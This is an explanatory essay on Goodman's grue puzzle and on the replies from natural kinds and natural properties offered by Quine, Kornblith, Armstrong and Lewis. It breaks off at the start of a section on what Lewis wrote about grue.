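# Natural Kinds and Natural Properties as Answers to Goodman's Grue Puzzle

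## What is the grue puzzle, and why might real likeness solve it?

The grue puzzle, also known as the new riddle of induction, is a problem about how observed cases support claims about unobserved ones. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman set it out in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose every emerald examined so far has been green. Most people would take this as evidence that the next one will be green too. A predicate is a word or phrase, such as "green" or "conducts electricity", that is true of some things and false of others. Goodman invented the predicate "grue", which is also true of all the emeralds examined so far but leads, by the same form of reasoning, to the prediction that the next one will be blue. Nobody believes this second prediction, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it.

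The philosophers W. V. Quine, D. M. Armstrong and David Lewis each developed a version of the reply that green things are really alike, that grue things are not, and that sound induction follows real likeness. Seeing why simpler replies fail makes theirs easier to understand.

### Grue and bleen

Pick a time t that is still in the future. A thing is *grue* if it is first examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. A thing is *bleen* if it is first examined before t and is blue, or is not examined before t and is green. For things that are green or blue, that leaves four cases:

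| Examined before t? | Colour | Grue or bleen? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Green | Grue |
| Yes | Blue | Bleen |
| No | Green | Bleen |
| No | Blue | Grue |

A grue emerald does not have to change colour, though many readers picture a green stone that turns blue at time t. In the definition, t concerns when somebody first examines the stone. An emerald that a jeweller examined last year, and that stays green forever, is grue. So is an emerald that has been blue since it formed and that nobody digs up until after t. If all emeralds were grue, some of the ones now underground would already be blue, and miners would have come across the green ones first. The wording has also mattered in the professional debate. *An Unnoticed Flaw in Barker and Achinstein's Solution to Goodman's New Riddle* argues that Barker and Achinstein, who proposed a solution to the puzzle, misread the two definitions, and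 that their arguments are irrelevant when the definitions are read as Goodman wrote them.

A gemologist examines emerald 1 before t and writes in a notebook that it is green. Nobody examines emerald 2 until after t. Because the gemologist examined emerald 1 before t, "emerald 1 is green" and "emerald 1 is grue" are equivalent, and one could rewrite the whole notebook in terms of grue without adding or losing information. Under the simplest rule of induction, which philosophers call enumerative induction, observed Fs that are G support the claim that all Fs are G. If G is "green", the notebook supports the claim that all emeralds are green, so emerald 2 should be green. If G is "grue", the notebook supports the claim that all emeralds are grue. But a thing that nobody examines before t is grue only if it is blue, so the same notebook and rule also lead to the conflicting prediction that emerald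 2 should be blue.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* points out that one can define infinitely many predicates like grue. If we replace "blue" with "red" or "purple" in the definition of grue, the notebook equally supports the forecast that emerald 2 is red or the forecast that it is purple, and a rule that supports every forecast is useless for forecasting.

The puzzle also arises without a dividing line in time. Kowalenko (2011), in *Reply to Israel on the New Riddle of Induction*, maintains that Goodman meant the fully general problem of projecting a characteristic from any set of things to any other, of which reasoning from past to future is one case. A gemologist who has handled only Colombian emeralds could define a predicate that is true of green stones from Colombia and blue stones from anywhere else, and would then face the same problem in predicting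 the color of Zambian emeralds.

### The symmetry argument

The natural reaction is that "grue" is illegitimate because a predicate's definition should not mention a particular time. The logician Rudolf Carnap similarly proposed in 1947 that induction should use only purely qualitative predicates and exclude "positional" ones, whose definitions refer to particular times or places.

Goodman replies that whether a predicate is positional depends on the language one starts from. English speakers start with "green" and "blue" and use them, plus a time, to define "grue" and "bleen". People who started with "grue" and "bleen" could define the English words in the same way. A thing is green if it is first examined before t and is grue, or is not examined before t and is bleen. A thing is blue if it is first examined before t and is bleen, or is not examined before t and is grue. These definitions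 fit the table, where the two green rows are an examined thing that is grue and an unexamined thing that is bleen. In this second language, the definition of "green" mentions a time, so a speaker who applied Carnap's ban would reject "green" and keep "grue".

Norton (2006), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, shows how strong this argument is. Swapping "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" throughout Goodman's definitions of "grue" and "bleen" turns them, sentence for sentence, into the definitions of "green" and "blue". So for any formal feature of "green", such as a shorter definition or the absence of a date, "grue" has a matching feature in the grue speaker's language. The grue speaker can also answer the objection that two green emeralds, one examined before t and one after, are the same in quality, while two grue emeralds examined at those times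 are not. "Same" is one more word, and the grue speaker can have a counterpart of it, on which grue things count as the same and green things do not.

Appeals to what would have happened meet similar resistance. It seems obvious that a green emerald on the jeweller's bench would still have been green, and so not grue, if nobody had examined it. This looks like a real difference between the two predicates. Warren (2021) sets out the mirror-image reply: the defender of grue can maintain that the same stone, unobserved, would have been grue and therefore not green. Insisting on the ordinary view then seems to assume the point at issue. Warren thinks this challenge fails on either of two ways of understanding it, but it shows how easily the symmetry between green and grue can be extended from their definitions to the tests meant to break it.

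The ban on times also excludes too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Projectibility* gives the example of occurring within 30 milliseconds of the Big Bang. This concept is tied to a position in time, but that alone does not disqualify it from a legitimate role in induction.

The symmetry rules out any test that looks only at the form of predicates and their definitions, but other kinds of test might still work. Norton argues this with an example about handedness. Imagine emeralds carved as right or left hands, and call one "reft-handed" if it is examined before t and right-handed, or is not examined before t and left-handed. The definitions of "right-handed" and "reft-handed" are as symmetrical as those of "green" and "grue". But a glove that fits one right-handed emerald will fit every other, whenever it is examined, whereas a glove that fits a reft-handed emerald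 examined before t will not fit one not examined before t. Whether the glove fits depends on the stones, not on the definitions. For colour, Norton thinks the relevant fact is that gems of one type generally share their physical properties, including colour. He grants that one must then ask how anybody knows this, and that the answer involves further inductions in gemology and chemistry.

### Hume's problem and Goodman's

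The older problem of induction comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who asked why we should expect any pattern to continue. Bread has always nourished people, but that does not guarantee that it will tomorrow. Hume argued that no reasoning can establish that inductive inferences will not lead us to false conclusions.

Goodman asks which regularity we should expect to continue. Even a proof that the future will resemble the past, which would answer Hume, would not help the gemologist decide, because later emeralds could resemble earlier ones either in being green or in being grue. Both regularities have held without exception so far, but at most one can hold after t. We therefore say very little by calling nature uniform unless we specify in what respects.

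Philosophers disagree about how new the puzzle was. Norton observes that people had long known a pattern can continue in many ways. In 1874, for example, the economist and logician William Stanley Jevons collected number sequences that follow an apparent law up to a point and then break it. Norton thinks the only new part is the symmetry argument, which, if sound, would show that no account of induction could favor one continuation over another.

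Goodman regarded Hume's problem, as people usually put it, as a pseudo-problem. He compared induction with deduction, reasoning in which the premises guarantee the conclusion. We justify a particular deduction by showing that it follows a valid rule, and we count a rule as valid because it fits, more or less, the deductions we are prepared to accept. When a rule clashes with a firm judgement, we revise one or the other until our rules and judgements agree. John Rawls later named this process "reflective equilibrium". Goodman held that induction can be justified in this way and that asking for any other justification is pointless. The remaining task is to state the rules that our considered practice follows, and grue shows that enumerative induction with no limit on its predicates is not one of them.

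### Projectibility and entrenchment

Goodman called a predicate *projectible* when its observed instances support applying it to unobserved cases. The contrast between projectible and unprojectible predicates also arises with ordinary words. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does. In Goodman's example, the fact that one man in a room is a third son does nothing to support the claim that every man in the room is. The two inferences have the same form. The copper generalisation also supports conclusions about cases that never arise, such as that this spoon would conduct if it were copper. But nobody concludes that a stranger would have been a third son if he had walked into the room.

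Goodman used the history of predicates to separate the good cases from the bad. A predicate is *entrenched* to the degree that people have used it, or a predicate true of exactly the same things, in past predictions. Past predictions using "grün" and "vert" therefore count toward the entrenchment of "green". A newly coined scientific term can also inherit entrenchment from a suitably related older one, so the rule does not forbid all new vocabulary.

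The test works by elimination. A hypothesis is a candidate if it has some positive instances, no counterexamples, and some cases still to check. When two candidates conflict and have equally good records, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if it overrides every candidate that conflicts with it. If two candidates conflict and neither is better entrenched, neither is projectible under Goodman's rules. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are both candidates. But people have made predictions with "green" for as long as they have had the word, and hardly anybody has made one with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched and the green hypothesis overrides the grue one.

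Goodman's rule is hard to fault as a description of what people do, but the common complaint is that it gives no reason to expect their predictions to succeed. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, an early examination of the proposal, concludes that it is inadequate as a solution, and the worry is easy to reconstruct. By Goodman's rule, a community that had always sorted stones into grue and bleen ought to expect blue emeralds after t, yet it is hard to believe that their habits of speech would affect the color of emeralds in the ground. The long history of successful predictions with "green" doesn't help, because every emerald that confirmed a prediction of green before t would also have confirmed a prediction of grue, had anyone made it. Up to t, the two predicates differ only in how often people have used them.

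Goodman would not have been much troubled by this. Like Hume, who traced induction to custom, he was describing how we choose between predicates such as "green" and "grue", and he thought that demanding a further guarantee revived the old pseudo-problem of justifying induction. Anyone who finds his answer unsatisfying needs something besides usage to favour "green".

### The reply from real likeness

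The obvious place to look for what makes a predicate projectible is the world. Perhaps people have projected "green" for so long because green things have something in common. If so, that common feature makes "green" projectible, and the word's entrenchment is only a symptom of it.

Things that have long shared a name may not be alike. The word "jade", for example, is old and familiar, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Kinds* (2008) notes that it covers two distinct minerals. A chemist who tests samples of one has little reason to extend the results to the other, however often people have called both "jade". Goodman's rules would let us reject the generalization after a counterexample turned up, but an appeal to likeness explains why we should have expected one.

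Philosophers often put the idea in terms of *natural kinds*, groupings that reflect how the world is divided, regardless of human interests. Samples of zinc form such a grouping, but Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar do not. Philosophers standardly require natural kinds to permit inductive inferences, and Quine held that projectible predicates are the ones that pick out kinds. But John Stuart Mill remarked that white objects share a quality without forming a kind, and the same seems true of green objects. Some versions of the reply, including Lewis's theory of natural properties, therefore appeal to the qualities things share as well as the kinds they belong to.

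But it is not enough to say that green things share a property, because grue things share one too if being grue counts as a property. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Similarity, Properties and Concepts*, Olson treats the riddle as a refutation of every view on which things are alike, at bottom, because they share a property, satisfy a concept or fall under a predicate. Most defenders of real likeness would not accept so sweeping a verdict, but they must still explain why sharing greenness makes things alike when sharing grueness does not.

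Even if they can supply one, there are three different questions it might answer, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

1. Which predicates do we project? This is a question about people, and psychology or the history of language could settle it. Entrenchment is an answer to this question.
2. Why has projecting those predicates worked? Here the answer has to mention the world as well as us, since a habit of sorting stones by colour would have been useless if the colours of emeralds had varied at random.
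3. Why are we justified in projecting them? An answer must give us a reason, before t, to expect emerald 2 to be green and not blue.

The third question is the hardest, and answering the second does not automatically answer it. "Grue" would have shared the successes that "green" has had so far, so explaining those successes is not enough to justify an expectation about emerald 2. The defender of real likeness also needs grounds for thinking that "green" marks a real likeness and "grue" does not, and that unexamined emeralds are like the examined ones.

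## Can an evolved sense of similarity explain why we project "green"?

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), Quine replied to Goodman that people are born with a tendency to treat some things as more alike than others. He held that green things are alike by this inborn standard while grue things are not, and that natural selection helps explain why the standard has served us well. But natural selection has worked only on what has already happened, and projecting "green" and projecting "grue" lead to different results only after t.

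### Ravens, kinds and similarity

Quine starts with a puzzle about ravens that the philosopher Carl Hempel raised in the 1940s. A black raven supports the claim that all ravens are black. That claim is logically equivalent to the claim that all non-black things are non-ravens, since only a non-black raven could refute either. A green leaf is a non-black non-raven, so by the simplest rule of induction it supports the claim about non-black things. It should then support the equivalent claim about ravens too, even though a leaf seems irrelevant to the colour of ravens.

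Quine proposed treating this as another case of unprojectible predicates. "Raven" and "black" are projectible, he suggested, but the complement of a projectible predicate (the predicate true of everything the original is false of) need not be. If "non-black" and "non-raven" are unprojectible, the leaf supports neither claim, while black ravens support both. Many philosophers of probability prefer to say that the leaf supports the raven claim, but only minutely, because non-black things vastly outnumber ravens. Hempel's puzzle alone is therefore not a sufficient reason to accept Quine's view of complements.

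Quine holds that a projectible predicate is true of all and only the things of a kind. Ravens form a kind, but non-ravens, which include leaves, teaspoons and Neptune, do not. Green emeralds form a kind because they are alike. A green emerald and a blue one can both be grue, but they are less alike than two green ones. Hatef (2024) points out in *Projectibility and Science* that Quine bases projectibility on similarity, whereas Goodman had based it on entrenchment.

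Quine wanted to define similarity or kinds in clearer terms, and he considered defining each by the other. If two things are more alike the more kinds they share, we need to know which sets of things are kinds, because if every set counts, everything is equally similar to everything else. In a world of n things, any two share exactly 2^(n−2) sets, since each of the other n−2 things can be in or out of a set that contains both. In a world of only two emeralds, a sapphire and a raven, the two emeralds would share four sets, and so would an emerald and the raven. Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) that any two things are alike in countless respects, so calling them similar tells us very little until we specify which respects matter.

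Defining kinds by similarity is no more successful. If a kind is everything sufficiently similar to some sample, even red things are hard to define as a kind, because a red ball may be more like an orange ball than like a red barn. Carnap had tried a subtler definition, on which the members of a kind are all more similar to one another than they all are to any one thing outside it. Goodman's counterexample, which Quine retells, is the set of everything that has at least two of the features red, round and wooden. Any two members share at least one of these features, and perhaps nothing outside the set resembles every member even that much. The set would then count as a kind under Carnap's definition, although it includes yellow croquet balls and red rubber balls but excludes yellow rubber balls.

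### An inborn standard

Quine kept the notion of similarity because learning from experience seems to require it. In his example, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without such a tendency, it could never form a habit, because it would treat no later occasion as similar to an earlier one. An animal can refine its standard of similarity through experience, but it needs a standard to begin with. Quine inferred that part of this standard must be inborn, and he called that part an innate spacing of qualities.

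Stemmer (1978), in *A Partial Solution to the Goodman Paradox*, describes a young child who is burnt by a fire and from then on avoids fires. The fire also belongs to the class of non-ravens, and to the class that contains all fires and all emeralds, but no child becomes afraid of emeralds. Stemmer calls the classes that a species relies on when it generalizes its innate generalization classes. He thinks that green things form such a class for humans, or come very close, and that grue things do not.

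An evolved sense of similarity plausibly explains which predicates people project, though the role of colour in it is open to dispute. In *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1987) observed that children do not learn colour words early, despite their parents' efforts, and took this to suggest that similarities of colour are not primary. Quine's argument can survive this observation, because however late children start to group things by colour, they group green things together and don't have to be trained not to group things by grue.

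### Why the standard suits the world

An inborn standard of similarity could have been useless for prediction, so Quine asked why ours fits nature's regularities well enough for our predictions to beat coin-tossing. He set aside why nature has regularities at all, on the ground that science has established that it does and we cannot ask for better than that. His partial answer was natural selection. Creatures that keep getting their inductions wrong have, as he put it, "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". If the spacing of qualities is heritable, then the spacings that led to better predictions will have tended to spread.

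Quine called colour "king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles". Colour helps foragers tell ripe fruit from leaves, and Quine supposed that this advantage was why our sense of similarity gives colour so much weight. But physicists do not need colours to state their basic laws, and he thought that colours would not qualify as kinds in basic physics.

Quine expected scientists to gradually replace our inborn standard of similarity. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo. Quine held that, in the scientific sense, two things are alike to the degree that they are interchangeable parts of the "cosmic machine" that scientists describe. A mature science may not need a general notion of similarity. People could once explain "soluble in water" only by comparing a substance to things that had already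 dissolved, but a chemist who knows which structure makes a substance dissolve can refer to that structure instead.

Green things are a kind by our inborn standard of similarity, which scientists outgrow. A mineralogist can expect emerald 2 to be green because traces of chromium or vanadium give emeralds their colour, which is a better reason than the look of emerald 1. But the mineralogist faces the same puzzle again. Every stone analysed so far also fits a law on which chromium makes emeralds green if somebody examines them before t and blue otherwise, and we would need a reason to reject that law.

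Quine was also more guarded about natural kinds than the title of his essay suggests. The essay treats similarity as purporting to be an objective relation in the world. But *On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine's Naturalism* (Hubálek, 2025) quotes a note in which Quine writes that relative similarity is objective and natural kinds are not, and then, two sentences later, that we project similarity on the world from our associations. Quine therefore gives only limited support to the hope that the line between green and grue lies wholly outside us.

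### Creatures that projected grue

In a thought experiment, two populations of foragers have lived side by side for a hundred thousand years. One expects the leaves of a certain edible plant to be green, and the other expects them to be grue, where t is the year 2100. Every leaf the foragers have examined was examined before t, so it was grue if and only if it was green. The two populations have therefore picked the same leaves, avoided the same poisons and raised the same number of children. They disagree about leaves that nobody will examine before 2100, but this disagreement has not yet affected what anyone eats.

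Natural selection needs differences in survival or reproduction, and there are none here. Goodman made this objection to a version of the evolutionary argument that Quine had published with Joseph Ullian. Stemmer, who had proposed his own evolutionary solution in 1971, came to accept Goodman's objection.

Past experience counts against grue-like predicates whose dates have passed, and natural selection could have eliminated creatures that relied on those with dates in the distant past. Foragers who expected any leaf first examined after 10,000 BC to be blue would have looked for the wrong plants from then on. Stemmer's example uses the year 1900, which is too recent for much natural selection, but predictions based on that version of grue have been failing for more than a century.

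Inferring from the failure of all those predicates that the ones with later dates will fail too is another induction, from dates that have passed to dates that have not. A person who expects emeralds to be grue, with t in 2100, can accept the entire record of earlier failures, because their own hypothesis predicts it. Stemmer adds that the puzzle has a spatial version, in which a thing is grue if it is green and on Earth, or blue and anywhere else. Our ancestors all lived on Earth, so their survival gives us no evidence about which predicate to use on Mars.

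Stemmer's remedy is to separate claims about the past from claims about the future. He argues that evolutionary theory can justify the inference that all emeralds *were* green, and that this inference isn't undermined by their also having been grue. To infer that they *will be* green, we must add the postulate that nature will remain "intuitively uniform", meaning uniform in the ways that suit our innate classes. He calls this postulate modest but admits that the evidence for it is incomplete, since inferences about grue have so far been equally successful.

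He also suggests that asking for a proof of the postulate would be almost like asking for a solution to Hume's problem, which is more than Goodman wanted. That seems too generous to the postulate, because it settles in what respects nature will stay uniform, which was Goodman's question rather than Hume's.

A different reply is that selection acts on inherited mechanisms, not on individual predictions. The pigments in a human eye react to light of certain wavelengths, and as far as anyone knows nothing in the visual system responds to the date. A forager who projected grue would need an extra mechanism to switch expectations at t, and there is no obvious reason for a mechanism that has never affected survival to evolve. This strengthens Quine's explanation of why people project "green". It also shows that the two sorts of forager can differ before t. If they could speak, they would give different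 answers today about what colour emerald 2 will be, even though this difference in their expectations has not yet harmed any of them.

But the reply depends on the mechanism carrying on in the same way. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *The New Riddle of Induction* says that such a solution requires only that our "sensory algorithm" respond the same way every time. A supporter of grue can accept this wording but take it to mean that an eye that has so far responded to grue things will keep responding to grue things after t. Goodman makes the general point in *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978) that whether things go on in the same way depends on what we regard as the same way. Our biological grounds for thinking that eyes will not start working differently on a set date are excellent, but they are inductive. Even if we were certain how our eyes would respond to green stones, we would still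 not know what colour the stones in the ground are.

### Relevant kinds

Goodman thought that explaining projectibility by kinds, as Quine did, was backwards. In a passage quoted in *Natural Kinds and Projectible Predicates*, he suggests that his theory of projectibility might instead give us a way to distinguish "genuine" kinds from "artificial" ones, with the entrenchment of a class as some measure of its genuineness.

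Goodman later preferred to speak of "relevant" kinds instead of natural ones. Hacking (2007) quotes his two reasons in *Natural Kinds: Rosy Dawn, Scholastic Twilight*. Goodman thought "natural" was a poor word for kinds such as musical works, psychological experiments and types of machinery. He also thought the word suggests that some kinds have an absolute priority, when the kinds in question are habitual, traditional or devised for a new purpose.

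Hacking sides with Goodman but thinks he may have overstated the case, because facts about nature often make a class relevant. Sailors and farmers distinguish cirrus clouds from cumulonimbus because doing so helps them predict the weather. They care about storms for their own reasons, but which clouds bring storms doesn't depend on them. This account recovers much of what Quine wanted without a master list of natural kinds. It doesn't decide between green and grue, though, because if t is still in the future, grue would have been just as useful so far to anyone who had used it.

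### Using science to defend induction

Biologists support the theory of evolution with inductions from fossils, breeding and genetics, and these inductions rely on predicates that biologists take to be projectible. Citing the theory as a reason to trust our choice of predicates therefore looks circular.

Quine anticipated the objection but was not troubled by it. He regarded philosophy as continuous with science, with "no first philosophy", meaning no position outside science from which a philosopher could certify its methods in advance. In his view, philosophers may therefore use any currently plausible scientific finding, including findings about how our species became good at prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Willard Van Orman Quine*, if Quine's naturalism is circular, he simply accepts the circularity.

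Quine's dismissal of the circularity charge is reasonable if the aim is to explain our inductive success. Nobody objects when an anatomist uses her eyes to study how eyes evolved. It is a much weaker defence of green against grue, because biologists who had always projected grue could use it too. They could report that creatures with bad inductive habits died out, infer that their own habits must be well adapted, and dismiss the charge of circularity because there is no first philosophy. Every specimen examined before t would fit their theory as well as ours. Quine could answer that we have to start from the science we have, which is true, but it gives us no reason to think that we were lucky in our starting point.

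Hatef raises the same problem for science as a whole. Many philosophers expect science to eventually tell us which predicates are projectible. But scientists reason inductively, so they could have succeeded only if they were already using suitable predicates.

### From our sense of similarity to the structure of kinds

Some philosophers have responded by putting less weight on our sense of similarity and more on the things we classify. The best-known attempt is Hilary Kornblith's *Inductive Inference and Its Natural Ground* (1993). As Sankey explains in *Induction and Natural Kinds Revisited*, Kornblith holds that the world contains natural kinds and that our minds sort things in a way that reflects them. He takes his account of kinds from Richard Boyd, for whom a natural kind is a cluster of properties that maintain and reinforce one another. If we find some of the properties in a thing,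 we can expect the rest. In *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) applies the model widely, including to social kinds that are important in explanation or induction.

Kinds of this sort would explain why scientists so often succeed with small samples. Hatef mentions Robert Millikan, who drew a conclusion about the charge of every electron from a fairly small number of oil drops, and Erwin Chargaff, whose rules for the composition of all DNA rested on nine types of organism. In Kornblith's example, someone who finds that one piece of copper conducts electricity and concludes that all copper does will do just as well as someone who tests many pieces, because copper is uniform in that respect.

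The words "in that respect" matter for emeralds because an emerald is a piece of beryl, and beryl comes in several colours, including the blue of aquamarine. (Gemologists reserve the name "emerald" for green stones, a complication that Goodman's example ignores.) A single sample would reveal beryl's crystal structure but not its range of colours, so anyone who reasons as Kornblith recommends must already know which properties the members of a kind share. Hatef similarly objects that inference from one sample is reliable when the sample belongs to a real kind, but knowing which groupings are real kinds already requires the discrimination we hoped to get from science.

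Hatef's own solution relies on philosophical arguments that scientific kinds are real, not on scientific method. He argues that human interests help cause scientists to form concepts such as *quark*, but that quarks, unlike money, do not depend on those interests for their existence. He concedes that this works only if the argument for realism does not rest on induction. A popular argument, which Kornblith also uses, is that the success of science would be a miracle if its categories did not correspond at least roughly to real kinds. That is an inference to the best explanation, and if such inferences depend on induction, the reasoning is circular again. Also, "green" and "grue" would have been equally successful before t, so that success cannot show which of them picks out a real kind.

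Sankey thinks Boyd's clusters suit living things better than physics or chemistry, and prefers Brian Ellis's view that the members of a kind share an essence, a set of intrinsic properties that makes them what they are. If all platypuses have the same essence, and webbed feet depend on it, the platypuses we have not seen will have webbed feet too. To escape the circle, Sankey argues that induction is reliable because the world contains such kinds, however we establish that it does. He assumes reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable method, even if the believer cannot show that the method is reliable.

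Essences do separate green from grue to some extent, since whether a stone is grue depends partly on when somebody examines it, and so being grue could hardly be part of an intrinsic essence. But the stones still underground might belong to a different kind from the ones in the notebook, just as samples of jade turned out to belong to two minerals. The philosopher Stathis Psillos, responding to an earlier version of Sankey's view, objected that if good inductions project essential properties and bad ones project accidental properties, we need an independent way to tell good inductions from bad. If the unexamined emeralds are of the same kind as the examined ones, and their colour depends on their essence, then a reliabilist can call the gemologist justified in expecting emerald 2 to be green. If they are of a different kind, the same reasoning would mislead the gemologist, and nothing in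 the notebook before t would show the difference.

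## How do universals and natural properties separate green from grue?

Armstrong and Lewis distinguish *abundant* properties from *sparse* ones. There is an abundant property for every class of things, however miscellaneous, while the sparse properties are the few that make things really alike. Grueness is an abundant property, so grue things share something in that undemanding sense. The dispute is over whether grueness is also sparse.

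Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, explains why abundant properties cannot account for likeness. He counts any class of actual or possible things as a property, so being a donkey is just belonging to the class of all actual and possible donkeys. Any two things then share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or nothing alike. Abundant properties include the natural divisions among things, but they include every other division too. Quine met the same problem when he tried to measure similarity by counting shared sets.

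### Armstrong's universals

In Armstrong's theory, a *universal* is a single entity that is wholly present in each thing that has it. If roundness is a universal, the same roundness is present in a silver coin and a gold coin, and the coins are alike because they share it. Things can belong to the same class without sharing a universal. For example, a gold ring and a wooden spoon both belong to the class of things that are golden or wooden.

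Armstrong holds that there are only as many universals as are needed to explain the objective likenesses and causal powers of things. A predicate can be meaningful without having a corresponding universal. "Accelerates through the speed of light" is meaningful, for example, but as far as physicists know, there is no such feature in the world. Philosophers therefore cannot infer which universals exist from the words we have, and scientists have to discover them.

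Armstrong accepts some complex universals, such as being golden and round, partly because the world might be infinitely complex and have no simplest features. But he rejects disjunctive ones, such as being golden or wooden, because two things can both fit that description without being alike in either respect. Two things that are golden and round are alike in both. "Grue" has the same defect as "golden or wooden", since a green stone and a blue one can both be grue. Lewis lists both "grue" and "first examined before 2000 A.D." among the supposed universals that Armstrong would reject.

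A grue speaker will object that "green" is the disjunctive predicate, since its definition in terms of "grue" and "bleen" contains an "or". Armstrong can reply that the order in which a language defines its words does not affect which universals exist. If greenness is a universal and grueness is not, then that is the difference between them, and "green" names a universal in every language, however long its definition. But scientists must still establish that the world contains this difference, which brings back the circularity in Quine's appeal to science.

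### Laws as relations between universals

*What is a Law of Nature?* (Armstrong 1983) uses universals to explain laws, and laws to support induction. Armstrong mainly argues against the regularity theory, on which a law of nature is only a pattern that holds without exception. The simplest version, which he takes from George Molnar, counts a statement as a law if it is a contingent generalisation that is true at all times and places and uses only "non-local" empirical predicates. Without the restriction on predicates, "all emeralds are grue" would be a law if it were true. But the restriction is close to Carnap's ban on positional predicates, so Goodman's reply to Carnap applies to it too.

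Armstrong discusses grue in his critique of the regularity theory and again in connection with scepticism about induction. He maintains that even regularity theorists need universals if they want laws to exist independently of our minds.

In Armstrong's theory, the law that Fs are Gs is a relation between two universals, F and G. He writes it N(F,G) and calls N "necessitation". Which universals N relates is contingent, but if N relates F to G, then every F must be G. Suppose for simplicity that being an emerald and being green are both universals. N could then relate being an emerald to being green, in which case all emeralds would have to be green. But N could not relate being an emerald to being grue, because there is no universal of being grue.

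Armstrong's defence of induction is an inference to the best explanation:

1. Every F that anybody has examined has been G.
2. The best explanation of this is that N(F,G) holds.
3. If N(F,G) holds, the Fs that nobody has examined are G as well.

Regularity theorists cannot easily use this argument. For them, the law that emeralds are green is just the fact that emerald 1 is green, emerald 2 is green, and so on. The colour of emerald 2 does not explain the colour of emerald 1. Armstrong concludes that no regularity theorist can escape scepticism about induction.

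The grue hypothesis fails at step 2 because no law could link emeralds to grueness. Its defender might instead propose two laws, one making emeralds green if somebody examines them before t and another making the rest blue. Armstrong can answer that being examined before t is not a universal either. But the defender could also keep the same universals and propose a relation exactly like N except that it lapses at t. This relation would explain the gemologist's notebook just as well as N does, so Armstrong would need a reason to prefer N. *Necessary connections and the problem of induction* (2011) similarly concludes that if people who believe only in regularities face a problem of induction, so do people who believe in necessary connections.

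Lewis objects to step 3 because he cannot see why it should be impossible for N(F,G) to hold while some F is not G. Armstrong says that a thing's being F "necessitates" its being G, which makes the connection sound obvious. Lewis replies that N cannot guarantee that every F is G by having that name, "any more than one can have mighty biceps just by being called 'Armstrong'". In the 1983 version of the theory, one law can defeat another, so an F may fail to be G if a further law interferes. Lewis thinks this complicates the mysterious connection without explaining it.

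A supporter of Armstrong could say that every theory takes something as basic, and that Armstrong's takes the relation N. That may be a fair defence of N as metaphysics. It is less helpful to the gemologist, who wanted a reason to think that the unexamined emeralds would match the examined ones, and who now has to accept without explanation that N makes them match.

### Lewis's natural properties

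Lewis suspends judgement about universals but insists that something must fill their role. He proposes that a small minority of the countless abundant properties are *perfectly natural*, and that sharing these properties makes things alike and is relevant to what things can cause. If there are universals, a property is perfectly natural when the things that have it are exactly the things that share a single universal. But someone who doesn't believe in universals can take it as a basic fact that some classes are natural and others are not. Anthony Quinton had defended a similar view in "Properties and Classes" (1957). Lewis's version adds merely possible things to the natural classes and drops any hint of a psychological account of what makes them natural.

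A third option is to start from resemblance, but Lewis found that the two-place relation "x resembles y" is not enough. This option needs a relation in which some things resemble one another and do not resemble certain others in the same way, with any number of things in either group. He thought the drawbacks of this approach might outweigh its benefits, though he knew of no decisive objection.

On all three versions, physicists can discover natural properties. Lewis's example is the finding that neutrinos are not all alike. This was surprising because it meant that some *natural* property distinguishes them. Everybody already knew that different neutrinos belong to different classes, because any two things do. Lewis doubted that anyone who treats all properties as equal could describe the discovery.

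Naturalness also comes in degrees. Being metallic may not correspond to any single universal, but a family of closely related universals could still make it fairly natural. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Properties*, Lewis later held that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and less complex definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. Suppose adjacency and charge are perfectly natural. Having a charged neighbour is then more natural than having an uncharged neighbour that itself has a charged neighbour. Green should likewise be more natural than grue, because a definition of grue must cover green, blue and the date of examination.

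### Why laws need a privileged vocabulary

Lewis's most direct argument for natural properties comes from his theory of laws, a sophisticated regularity theory. Following Mill and Frank Ramsey, he holds that the laws are the regularities in the best true system of statements about the world, meaning the one that best balances simplicity and information. A long list of particular facts lacks this balance because it isn't simple, as does "everything is what it is," which is uninformative.

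Simplicity, however, depends on vocabulary. For any system S, no matter how complicated, we can invent a predicate F that is true of everything in each possible world where S is true and of nothing in any other world. The single axiom ∀xFx ("everything is F") is then true in exactly the worlds where S is true, so it carries the same information as S. If predicates like F are allowed, every system has a maximally simple formulation, and we no longer have to sacrifice information for simplicity. The best system will then imply every truth, and every regularity will be a law, including the accidental fact that all the men in some room are third sons.

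Lewis's remedy is to compare systems only when their axioms use predicates for perfectly natural properties. F is far from perfectly natural, so anyone who uses it must write out its definition, which brings back all the complexity of S.

Forbidding F and a few other silly predicates is not enough, as Gómez Sánchez (2022) shows in *Naturalness by Law* with a property she calls "schmass". Her example assumes that Newton's law F = ma (where F now means force) is the only law of our world. A thing's schmass is the same as its mass, except in Newtonian worlds that contain only two particles, where it is the square root of its mass. Our world has more than two particles, so everything in it has a schmass equal to its mass. "Force equals schmass times acceleration" is therefore as accurate and as short as Newton's law. Schmass is related to mass much as grue is related to green, except that schmass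 and mass differ in other possible worlds rather than after a certain date. Only a prior preference for one vocabulary over another can rule schmass out.

The argument gives philosophers who like Lewis's theory of laws a good reason to believe in natural properties. But it is about what makes a regularity a law, and a best system summarises the whole history of a world. Whether "all emeralds are green" is part of our world's best system, even as a consequence of the axioms, depends partly on emeralds that nobody will examine until after t. Someone could therefore accept everything Lewis wrote about laws and still not know what colour those emeralds are.

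### What Lewis wrote about grue

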